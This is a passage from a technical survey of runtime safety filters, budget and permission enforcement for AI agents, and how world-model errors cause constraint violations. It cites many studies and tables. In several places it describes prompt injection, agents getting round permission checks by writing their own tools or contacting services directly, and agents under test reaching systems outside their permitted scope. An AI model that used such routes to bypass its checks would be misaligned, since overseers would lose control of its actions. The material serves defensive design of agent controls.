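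The filter tested in the experiments simplifies the error regions and softens the constraints, which the paper acknowledges breaks the formal guarantees. On a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone, it substantially reduced violations compared with an earlier neural-network filter and performed the tasks about as well as learning without a filter. These results support the certainty check as a practical improvement, but they don't test the version with formal guarantees. The networks can also agree and still be wrong. If all their training data come from dry roads, they may all wrongly predict that a car can brake at 5 m/s² on ice.

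### Policies that propose several actions

A safety filter that stays close to a single proposal can leave the system safe but stuck. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) study a car that can park in any of four places. The policy proposes a path to each place and weights each one. Their filter treats the four paths as one probability distribution and looks for the permitted path with the highest probability density, so it can switch to another path if a wall blocks the preferred one.

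They compared it with two filters. One follows only the highest-weighted path, and the other corrects all four paths separately, then picks the result with the best predicted short-term return. A run succeeded if the car reached any parking place within 50 seconds without a collision. The table shows the number of successes out of 50 runs.

| Filter | Wall, 1 s horizon | Wall, 2 s horizon | Open, 1 s horizon | Open, 2 s horizon |
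|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weighted path only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Four separate corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Combined distribution | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

None of the filters allowed a collision, so all the failures were cars that stopped or stalled. The combined method took about 80 milliseconds per step, short enough for the 100-millisecond control interval, while the four separate corrections took 237 to 351 milliseconds on average.

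The method has no safe terminal set or backup controller and doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. It also has no error bound, because the filter treats the vehicle model as exact. These omissions matter little in the simulation, because the car's speed reaches the commanded value within one step. Even at its top speed of 3 m/s, the car travels only 0.3 m after a command to stop. The experiment shows that the choice of objective can prevent stalling, but it hardly tests whether the filter would brake early enough in a car with a realistic stopping distance.

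### Filters that learn without a model

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the transition model from the runtime calculation. For a linear system with linear limits, the model affects only the coefficients of the filter's constraints. The method learns these coefficients by reinforcement learning, with penalties for breaking a limit or changing the policy's proposed action. To save time, the filter runs a fixed number of solver steps, and ten are usually enough.

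In simulations of a cart-pole, a point mass and a system of four water tanks, the learned filter had no violations in any reported setting. It needed about 1% to 3% as many arithmetic operations as a model-based predictive filter. When the proposed actions were very noisy, the model-based filter broke the limits in 68% of steps in one cart-pole task, compared with 23% without a filter. At the highest noise level, its optimisation problem had no solution.

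The comparison puts the model-based filter at a disadvantage. The filter used a linear approximation of the cart-pole without tightening the constraints to allow for the approximation error. Yin and colleagues also count an unsolvable planning problem as a failure, whereas Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm would shorten the horizon. The filter failed on the point mass too, even though its linear model appears to match that system exactly. With a suitable terminal set, the filter shouldn't fail there once it has found a first plan, so the version tested probably didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

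The learned filter has no separate backup controller or error bound, so its safety depends on its training. Yin and colleagues describe a calculation that could prove afterwards that the filter always moves a linear system from one safe state to another. However, the calculation requires the system's true transition matrices, so the engineer still needs a model to verify the filter. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges. The paper doesn't report its result for any of the tested filters.

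### Training a policy with the filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not make the policy perform worse, although engineers often expect filters to do so. A perfect filter uses the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. It allows every action that is certain to keep the system in that set and replaces all others. Every policy is then safe when combined with the filter, and every policy that was already safe behaves as before. The best policy under the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy.

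The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set and that the transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time. Its requirement for a perfect filter is hard to meet. If the car's brakes always achieve 5 m/s², a filter designed for 4 m/s² is too strict, because it stops the policy from holding its speed between 11 m and 13.5 m from the wall. If the brakes sometimes achieve only 4 m/s², the earlier intervention is necessary and doesn't reduce reward relative to the best safe policy.

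The policy has to train with the same filter it will use in operation. The theorem doesn't cover a policy trained without the filter, as in neural-progressive hedging. Such a policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, causing repeated interventions and jerky behaviour.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It led to fewer violations than two unfiltered training methods, but didn't eliminate them. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a stop safely. It had no violations during training in either task, across five random seeds. The policies trained with each filter matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered methods.

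The simulation-based filter didn't need an accurate safety estimate, because each successful simulation showed a way to stop. This depends on the simulator being accurate, and the paper gives no bound on its error. It also depends on stopping being safe, which is true here because the walls and pillars don't move.

### Backups for software agents

All these experiments use simulated physical systems, where the designer usually knows a safe state, such as a stopped car or a hanging pendulum. A software agent may not have an obvious equivalent. If the analyst's agent stops early, the only harm is an incomplete answer. But if the agent has rented a cloud server at 2 dollars an hour and stops without shutting it down, a 10-dollar budget runs out in five hours. The backup controller therefore has to shut down the server before stopping the agent, and the filter has to reserve enough money to pay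 for the server while this happens.

Undoing recent actions is another possible backup. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new database by copying them, directing users to the new database and then deleting the old one. Until the deletion, the agent can direct users back to the old database, provided that the old database also receives any new records. The filter should therefore allow the deletion only if the new database is already a safe end state, for example because a check has found every record there and the service is working. A payment to another company or an email to a customer needs the same caution, because the agent can't reliably reverse it.

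An agent can also hand the task over to a person, but this works only if the system stays safe until that person responds. In the meantime, a fixed script could keep a service running with its last working settings. Like a physical backup controller, the script needs testing in the states where the filter would use it, including those where a tool has failed or the agent can no longer access the tool.

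The filter's objective also needs to change, because there is no natural distance between two tool calls. A filter could accept or reject each proposal, as INTENT does, or take several from the policy and choose the one the policy ranks highest among those with a safe continuation. If no proposal has a safe continuation, the filter runs the backup. To do this reliably, it has to check before each action that the backup would still work afterwards.

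## Can runtime planning enforce permissions as well as budgets?

A filter has to predict what the next action will do to determine whether a backup will still work afterward. Many other constraints on software agents can be checked with less information. The table sorts them by what a runtime check requires.

| Constraint | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on an action | Never contact a server outside the approved list | The proposed action |
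| Budget | Spend no more than the 8 units left | The balance and a cap on the next cost |
| Rule on sequences | No external messages after reading customer records | A record of past actions |
| Avoiding dead ends | Always be able to deliver the report | A transition model |

Enforcing a ban requires no prediction and works for any policy. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, considers a program that checks the target of every proposed call against an authorised list and runs only the calls that match. No executed call can then leave the authorised scope, even if an attacker has taken control of the agent. Putting the same rule in the agent's prompt only makes a forbidden call less likely. An attacker can still cause one by planting text in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

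For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for AI coding agents. A single event, such as a command or a network connection, is enough to check 29% of the rules, and another 38% concern the contents of files. A further 16% depend on earlier events. For example, a rule may require the agent to run the tests before committing a change. The other 17% concern things like how the agent explains itself, which the operating system can't check. Nearly two thirds of the checkable rules refer to something like "the full test suite", which someone has to translate into the actual commands for that project.

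### Budgets and the cap on the next cost

Suppose an agent has 8 units left in its budget and proposes a call that uses 2 units 75% of the time and 10 units otherwise. The call uses 4 units on average, so a check on the average allows it, and 25% of the time the agent exceeds its budget by 2 units. A check on the cap of 10 units rejects the call. This check keeps the agent within budget and doesn't require any probabilities, but 75% of the time the call it rejects would have fit the budget.

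INTENT avoids this trade-off because every tool in its setting has a fixed price per call, so the most a call can cost is known in advance. Calls to a language model are harder to cap because their cost depends on the length of the response. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, limits each response to the number of tokens (word fragments) left in the budget, so the call can go ahead but the answer may be cut short. The framework can't cap dollars this way because it doesn't have the models' prices. Instead, it stops the run once the recorded dollar balance reaches zero, by which time the last call may have overspent.

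*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets. Its method reserves an upper bound on the cost before each call and refunds the unspent part afterwards. With 20 units left, the agent in the example would reserve 10, spend 2 and get 8 back. If the call fails, the agent loses the whole reservation. The guarantee against overruns holds only if the estimate is a true upper bound and the provider reports its charges honestly.

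Reservations are also necessary when agents share a budget. If two agents each see a balance of 12 and each make a call that could cost 10, they can spend 20 between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) therefore requires the check and the reservation to happen in one indivisible step. When an agent delegates work, Concordat subtracts the new agent's allowance from the original agent's budget. An earlier version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by delegating.

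A call with an unknown outcome is harder to account for. Suppose an agent with permission to buy one item sends the order and gets no reply. The shop may have completed the order, so trying again could buy a second item. Software usually prevents this by giving both attempts the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent that gets no reply may make a new plan with different wording or another tool, which the shop would then treat as a new order. If *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, can't establish what happened, it counts the maximum reserved amount as spent, which protects the budget but can't undo the purchase.

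### When a permitted action blocks the task

Suppose an agent has to send an outside partner a report on refunds by region. It may read customer records, but once it has read them, it may no longer send external messages. The agent reads the records, calculates the totals and writes the report. The permission check then correctly blocks the email, and the agent can't finish its task. A planner that looked ahead would have used an aggregate table that contains the regional totals and no customer records.

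Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, explain why ordinary access control can't express this rule. They define a policy check as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, its past actions, the proposed action, and facts shared across agents. Access control usually uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can forbid or allow all external messages but can't base the decision on what the agent has already read. The shared facts matter when one agent reads the records and another sends the message.

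The check can use a few stored values, updated after each action, instead of rereading the whole history at every step. For the refund report, it needs one yes/no value, which becomes yes when the agent reads customer records. For "run the tests before committing", the value becomes yes when the tests pass and goes back to no when the agent edits the code. Kaptein and colleagues find that a few such values are enough for all eight of their example policies. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

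### Adding the balance and permissions to the state

The planner can treat both constraints as an ordinary planning problem by adding what it needs to remember to the state. Let x describe the agent's progress on the task, b its remaining budget, and r whether it has read customer records (1 for yes, 0 for no). After an action a with cost c, the new values are:

- b′ = b − c
- r′ = 1 if r = 1 or a reads customer records, and 0 otherwise

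In state (x, b, r), the agent may take any action whose maximum cost is at most b, except that it may not send an external message when r = 1. The rule about past actions is now a rule about the current state, as a Markov decision process requires. Since b and r are simple to update, the planner needs a forecast mainly for x, such as whether the aggregate table will contain the right totals.

Planning for the budget and the permission together can give a different answer from checking each one separately. Suppose reading the customer records costs 1 unit, the aggregate table costs up to 6, and sending the report costs 1. The smallest balance that guarantees delivery is then:

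| Data obtained | Customer records read? | Balance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 7 |
| Aggregate table | No | 1 |
| Any | Yes | No balance is enough |

A planner that ignored the permission would reserve only 2 units, enough to read the records and send the report. With 3 units left, reading the records would pass both the budget and permission checks, but the agent could no longer deliver the report. Under the joint calculation, an agent with 8 units can spend at most 1 on anything else before it gets the table.

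Some systems reserve part of the budget for the final output without simulating the task. Agentic Security recommends reserving 5 to 10% for reporting. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) restricts an agent that has used much of its budget and produced nothing to actions that create a draft or another usable result. Neither rule would stop the agent from reading the customer records, because both account only for its spending.

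### Why averaging doesn't suit permissions

Progressive hedging is a poor fit for the expanded state because it averages plans. Suppose the agent can either read the records and keep the report internal, or use the table and send the report externally. Both plans follow the rules, but their average is half a read and half an external message. Rounding both up would have the agent read the records and send the report externally, which is forbidden. As with the earlier yes/no tool call, the algorithm may also never converge.

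A majority vote can even break a rule that applies in every scenario. Suppose an agent may read at most two of three datasets, because all three together would identify customers. In three equally likely scenarios, the best plans are to read datasets 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, respectively. Each dataset gets two of three votes, so the majority plan is to read all three.

A safer method is to list the permitted next actions and test each one in every scenario. Among the actions that have a permitted continuation in every scenario, the planner then chooses the one that uses the least budget. This avoids averaging but can take a lot of computation. With 20 calls and 32 scenarios, the planner would run 640 simulations for a single step, which is slow if each one requires several responses from a language model.

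### Tool use under a hard spending limit

Liu and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark for agents that use online tools. Each task had a budget of 50 units and offered 20 tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 units per call. The table shows results for two language models, GPT-4.1 mini before the slash and GPT-5 nano after it.

| Method | Runs within budget (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Average spending |
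|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 34.5 / 24.7 | 19.1 / 18.1 | 102.1 / 145.8 |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2 / 87.6 | 30.9 / 48.5 | 43.4 / 38.1 |
| Search that drops unaffordable branches | 100 / 100 | 44.9 / 57.2 | 35.2 / 35.6 |
| One simulated future per proposal | 100 / 100 | 58.9 / 71.4 | 27.1 / 31.9 |
| INTENT | 100 / 100 | 63.8 / 76.0 | 24.9 / 29.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 32.8% of tasks even with prices in its prompt. Every method that blocked unaffordable calls stayed within the budget in all tasks, and the forecast helped the agents solve more tasks for less money. With GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT solved 63.8% of tasks, compared with 53.0% for the best earlier method that enforced the budget. INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without price information, and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano.

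The main comparison doesn't include an agent with only a payment gate, which would show more directly how much the forecast adds. The prices are also random, so an expensive tool is no better on average than a cheap one. The analyst's choice between free searches and a premium data feed is harder because the feed may be worth its price.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes the remaining tool calls and tokens in the state and subtracts what each step uses. Its method explores several lines of research as branches of a tree. A language model gives each branch a value V, and the method chooses a branch to extend with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where r is the fraction of the budget left. The search therefore concentrates on the most promising branch as the budget runs out. If two branches have values 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of being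 chosen at the start and a 94% chance with a quarter of the budget left.

On four sets of questions that require facts from several sources, this method did better than running independent attempts in parallel. With a small budget, it outperformed parallel attempts that had four times the resources. Its cost formula charges only for successful tool calls, whereas the analyst would also pay for failed lookups. The method also explores by making real calls instead of simulating them. This works for searches, but an agent can't take back an external email when it switches to another branch.

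### Planning around permissions

An agent can avoid blocked actions by considering permission rules as it plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that does this. It uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from it. The labels record who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A rule can then block a message unless every recipient may read its contents. This is more precise than banning all external messages once the agent has read customer records.

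Prudentia runs on top of FIDES, an earlier system that enforces such rules but doesn't tell the agent about them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper on FIDES, suggested that an agent aware of the rules would be better at avoiding violations. Prudentia describes the rules to the agent and asks it to write down its next steps before opening untrusted data. It also lets the agent ask a person to approve the data itself. If an email contains ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

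On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, Prudentia reduced human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It also completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval. The approval count covers only successful tasks in runs without attacks and assumes a person would approve every request. Prudentia has no separate transition model, so it relies on the language model to predict which data a tool will return. A wrong prediction can cause an extra approval or an unfinished task, but the underlying checks still apply.

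For Zhou and Zhang, the general aim is to find a plan that does the task well enough and needs only permissions the agent already has. The plan that uses the aggregate table meets this condition for the refund report. The other plan, even with only the permissions it needs, would still let the agent send messages after reading customer records. The agent may first have to check whether the table contains the right totals, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration before the main task.

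### Where current systems check permissions

Many products set fixed boundaries before the agent starts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex turns network access off by default, and Claude Code can restrict an agent to listed hosts and directories. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents stuck in loops, notes that the main programming frameworks also let developers limit the number of turns. These boundaries need no forecast, but most don't depend on what the agent has already done.

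Other systems check each tool call. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) presents AgentWarden, which uses a learned policy to choose which tools an agent can see and fixed rules to ban dangerous ones. In a test with 500 tasks, it blocked all 70 attempts to run shell commands. On the AgentDojo benchmark, however, it reduced the success rate of prompt injections only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Banning tools does little to stop an attacker who can misuse a tool the task needs, such as email.

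A check on tool calls can also miss what happens inside a tool. If an agent writes and runs a script that commits code, the check may detect only a request to run a script. ActPlane moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can also observe the programs that the script starts. ActPlane labels processes and files to apply rules that depend on earlier events.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 simulated coding sessions, 114 of which contained a violation. They counted an outcome as correct if the agent corrected a violation or completed permitted work without being wrongly blocked. With ActPlane, the outcome was correct in 75.8% of sessions, compared with 45 to 49% for a language-model reviewer, pattern matching on tool calls, and FIDES. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. It missed many of the others because a language model had translated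 the rules too narrowly, and one round of revision raised detection to 94.7%. The checks added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and at most 8.4% to a more demanding software build.

Explaining why an action was blocked also helps the agent comply. When ActPlane's feedback identified the broken rule and how to comply with it, 97.7% of detected violations ended in compliance, compared with 31.4% when the feedback was a generic refusal. INTENT's feedback on blocked calls serves the same purpose.

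Tripathi and colleagues combine permissions, budgets and human approvals in one check before each action. Their system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of tasks. Because the system did not intervene in the other 5.2% of violations, it did not enforce a hard constraint as tested.

### Actions that bypass the check

A permission check can block only the actions that pass through it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the execution boundary as the last point at which a system can deny an action before it has an outside effect. How engineers deploy the system determines whether every route to that effect crosses the boundary. For example, an agent that can write code may be able to contact a service directly instead of using the tool that checks its requests. Even ActPlane can miss a commit if its rule names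 the standard Git program and the agent writes its own version, although the resulting file writes and network connections remain visible.

A restriction can also be lost between two systems that both work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the agent's credential grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

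In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed incidents in which agents under test reached systems outside their permitted scope. One way to block such access is to keep passwords and other credentials in a separate program that carries out only approved requests. The agent can still try to contact a service directly, but it has no credentials to log in with. This doesn't protect services that require no credentials or have a security flaw that lets the agent bypass them, so the operator also has to restrict the agent's network connections.

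## How does an error in the transition model lead to a broken constraint?

A planner can check every action and still break a constraint, because it checks only the consequences that its transition model predicts. Suppose the analyst's agent retries a 3-dollar filings lookup until it succeeds, with no payment gate to enforce the 10-dollar cap. If the first three attempts fail, the fourth brings the total to 12 dollars. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.75, independently of the others, this happens in 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of runs. The planner can underestimate this risk for four reasons.

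| Source of error | In the example | Actual risk | Would more samples from the model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few scenarios | The model is right, but 32 sampled runs happen to contain no overrun (a 60% chance) | 1.6% | Yes |
| Wrong probabilities | Attempts succeed half the time, not three quarters | 12.5% | No |
| Missing states or actions | The database is down all day on 5% of days, and the model has no such state | 6.5% | No |
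| Change over time | The success rate fell from 75% to 50% after engineers fitted the model | 12.5% | No |

Faster computers help only with the first problem. The other three errors are in the model, so they would remain even if the planner had unlimited computing time.

### How many scenarios are enough

A planner that relies on sampled scenarios treats an event missing from its sample as impossible, so it may choose an action that breaks a constraint if the event occurs. Ghosh and colleagues drew a sample of 200 demand scenarios for each decision in their bike-sharing experiment. If the scenarios are independent, an event that has a 1% probability will be missing from about 13% of such samples (0.99²⁰⁰). Over 36 decisions, about five samples would miss the event.

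For convex problems, a theory known as the scenario approach gives a sufficient number of samples. The planner chooses d numbers, such as the water releases for the next ten days, and the choice has to satisfy the constraints in all N sampled scenarios. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives the bound as

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

ε is the highest acceptable probability that the chosen plan breaks a constraint in a new scenario, and β is the risk of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the plan's actual probability of breaking a constraint exceeds ε. With ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the bound is 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios. The exact condition in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) is harder to calculate but requires only about 640 scenarios.

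The term d accounts for the optimiser's ability to fit its plan to the scenarios drawn. A plan fixed before the draw needs only 270 scenarios without a violation to support the same claim. Lowering ε takes many more scenarios. To keep the risk below 5% over 50 decisions, a planner could allow a 0.1% risk per decision, but the bound then rises to about 47,600 scenarios per decision. No finite number of scenarios gives ε = 0, so sampling can support a chance constraint but not a hard one.

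The bound also requires the cost to be a known function of the plan. Progressive hedging averages the cost over the same scenarios that impose the constraints, so the bound doesn't necessarily apply to this method.

Tool calls aren't convex, but a planner that chooses from a short list can use a simpler argument. A call with a true risk above 5% passes all N scenarios with probability at most 0.95ᴺ. With 20 possible calls, the probability that at least one such call passes all N is at most 20 × 0.95ᴺ, which drops below one in a million at 328 scenarios. With only 32 scenarios, a single such call could pass up to 19% of the time.

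All these numbers assume independent samples from the true distribution, which *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) includes in its definition of the method. A runtime planner samples from its transition model instead, so its 953 scenarios limit the risk to 5% only in the model. If the model underestimates the probability of breaking the constraint by 10 percentage points, the real risk could be 15%, and more scenarios would not reduce it.

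### Small errors over many steps

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the model's distribution for the next state is within total variation distance ε of the real one, for every state and action. How wrong can the predicted probability of a violation be after H steps?

Suppose the same policy runs in a series of environments. In the first, the model generates all H transitions. In each later one, reality generates one more transition from the start of the run and the model generates the rest, until reality generates all H. Two neighbouring environments differ at only one transition. Their runs have the same probabilities before it, and both environments follow the same rules after it. At that transition, the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ε, so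 the probability of a violation also differs by at most ε. Getting from the model to reality takes H such changes, so the total difference in the probability of a violation is at most Hε.

For ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound is 0.5. A policy with a predicted risk of 2% could then break its constraint in as many as 52% of runs. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) track the overlap between the two distributions after each step and find that at least (1 − ε)ᴴ remains after H steps. This improves the bound to 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, or 0.395 in the example.

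Errors come close to this bound when they all make a violation more likely and nothing reverses them. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the system enters a state with probability ε at each step and never leaves it, and the model omits this transition. For the analyst's agent, each call could have a 1% chance of causing the provider to lock the account permanently. After 50 calls, the probability that the account is locked is 39.5%, but the model's predicted probability is still zero.

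Errors can also cancel. Suppose lookups succeed 85% of the time in the morning and 65% in the afternoon, while the model assumes 75% all day. The one-step error is 0.1, so over 20 lookups the bound Hε is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet with ten lookups in each half of the day, the model correctly predicts 15 successes on average, and its forecast of total spending is nearly right. Errors about things that don't affect the constraint also do no harm.

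Total variation distance is a poor measure of error in positions and speeds. If two deterministic models predict positions 1 mm apart, the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, even though the difference may not matter. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) instead bounds the gap between the predicted and real states after k steps by ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). Here ε is the largest gap that one step of prediction can introduce, and the real system multiplies the gap between two states by at most L in one step. With a 1 mm error and 50 steps, the bound is just under 1 cm for L = 0.9, 5 cm for L = 1 and 1.16 m for L = 1.1. A system that damps out disturbances is much easier to predict far ahead than one that amplifies them. With replanning, these errors build up only over the planning horizon.

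Experiments confirm that model errors can accumulate, but these errors don't always explain why long plans fail. In tests in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods that trained policies on simulated steps performed clearly worse as the simulations grew from one step to five. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separated model error from other causes by replacing the learned model with the real simulator. The planner simulated five steps of a robot task and chose the actions that ended closest to a target. As the target moved from five to 20 steps away, success fell from 92% to 41% even with the real simulator. The learned model reached 40% at 20 steps, so almost all of the failure came from scoring a short plan by its distance to a distant target. Longer simulations improved success despite the added prediction error.

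One-step accuracy can be a poor guide to planning performance for the same reason. Planning with a model discussed in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. Neither experiment tested constraints, but a planner's designer could use Alrasheed and colleagues' method to check whether violations come from the model or the planner's objective.

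### How optimisation finds the model's errors

Even if a model's errors average to zero, the plan that looks safest is likely to be one whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each have a true risk of 5%, and its risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points, below zero, so the plan that looks safest has an estimated risk of about 0%.

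When the transition model is wrong, choosing among many plans makes constraints less reliable. If the operator allows a 1% risk, each of 100 plans has a 2.3% chance of appearing to comply, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will, and the planner will choose from those that do. A safety filter has the same weakness because it accepts an action if it finds any continuation that looks safe.

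*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the optimizer's curse. The effect is weaker when the plans share the same error, because no plan then gains an advantage, or when the true risks differ by much more than the errors do. A wider search makes it stronger. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" because searching for high predicted returns leads it to the model's optimistic errors.

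The accumulation bound still holds for the plan an optimiser selects, because ε is the largest error over all states and actions. But engineers usually measure the average error on test data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that an optimiser concentrates on action sequences where the error makes the predicted outcome look better, even if such errors are rare in the data. A low average error therefore doesn't imply that ε is small for the planner.

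*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a model's ranking of policies differs from the true ranking, and neither ranking has all policies tied, the model puts at least one pair of policies strictly in the wrong order. The model's errors therefore can't be limited to rating unequal policies as equal. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy. It doesn't show that the difference between the two policies is large or that a planner will choose the worse one.

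The paper also bounds the size of such reversals. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and the one-step total variation error is at most 0.01. Up to an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of 11 steps, one policy's total discounted reward can't be more than 1 higher in the model while the other's is more than 1 higher in reality. Extending this horizon to 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.0001, so a horizon about nine times as long needs a model 100 times as accurate. The same result applies to a side cost of up to 1 dollar per step.

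Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a longer search affects real plans. In one task, a simulated agent had to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner used the cross-entropy method. In each round it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and used them to centre the next round's samples. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round from the same starting point.

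| Rounds of search | Share of 148 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the results got worse. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that a plan from at least one round had solved. Comparisons between plans also became less reliable. At round 10, an average of 85% of the predicted cost difference between two candidates was real, but by round 20 only 44% was. The predicted cost was about as low for failing plans as for successful ones, so the planner couldn't use it to detect the failures.

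Tian and colleagues traced the error to the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model's error on held-out data was normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake. The optimiser exploited the mistake by choosing actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected positions, the planner solved 82% of the problems and failed on only 5% of those it had solved in an earlier round.

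In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. Replanning helped in the wall task, where the planner solved 88 per cent of the problems by its second plan with searches of only ten rounds. Replanning lets an agent try again after missing a door, but it can't undo a broken hard constraint.

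Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested a planner on a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. The planner used a model trained on recorded data and required every plan to keep a chosen distance from the hazards, according to the model. With that distance set to zero, at 97% of steps the planner found a plan that met the safety constraint in the model, yet 57% of the 30 episodes ended in a violation. An episode could last 1,000 steps, so a failure rate below 0.1% per step would be enough to produce this result.

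A margin of 0.5 m reduced violations to 7% in this task. In a harder task with more obstacles, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m reduced violations from 37% to 13%. At 0.5 m, violations rose to 43%, and the planner more often found no permitted plan nearby. With a margin of at least 0.1 m, 93% to 98% of violations followed soon after a plan that broke the safety constraint in the model. In those cases the model had predicted the danger, but the planner had no backup controller.

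Younger's results give only weak evidence that a wider search makes violations more common. In the easier task, with margins of at least 0.1 m, the cross-entropy method's violation rate rose from 18% to 26% when it drew 128 times as many action sequences. With 120 episodes per setting, that increase could be chance. Another sampling method's rate rose from 23% to 24%, and the rates changed little in the harder task.

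### What the model leaves out

If the model gives an event probability p, then N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 1 when p = 0, however large N is. If a planner's model leaves out locked accounts, the planner can draw a million scenarios and none will include one. Minimising CVaR doesn't help either, because it gives more weight to the worst outcomes the model can produce, and a locked account isn't among them. Designers can add a rare event they know about to the scenarios by hand, but not one that nobody has thought of.

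The transition model can also leave out actions by someone else, such as a second agent that spends from the same account. Every change in the balance is then modeled as a result of the first agent's purchases. The forecast can be accurate for months and then fail the first time both agents buy something in the same hour.

Real data can expose an event missing from the model only if the event occurs during data collection. An event with a 1% chance of occurring in each observation would be absent from 300 independent observations about 5% of the time. The planner may also take the system into situations that the data-collecting policy never reached. Younger notes that when a model learns only from recorded data, new experience never corrects its predictions for actions outside those data.

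Some safety filters use disagreement between several learned models as a warning, but it can fail to reveal what the transition model omits. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement within an ensemble stayed low throughout the area, including the slippery zone. In the example runs, earlier safety filters that relied on the world model reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

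A model that was accurate when engineers built it can become wrong in the same way, for example when a dry road freezes. More data from before the change only make the planner more certain of the old probabilities. The accumulation argument also covers gradual change, because the bound is the sum of the one-step errors even when they differ. If the error starts at zero and grows by 0.0001 per step, the predicted risk can be wrong by up to 12.75 percentage points after 50 steps and 50.5 points after 100, so doubling the length of the run makes the bound about four times as large.

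Comparing predictions with what happens can reveal both kinds of error, and Cao and Bansal use this comparison to make their filter more cautious. But the prediction error rose only when the car entered the slippery zone. If the filter becomes more cautious only then, the car must still have enough room to avoid the obstacle at the higher speed.

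## Which methods still help when the model is wrong or the world changes?

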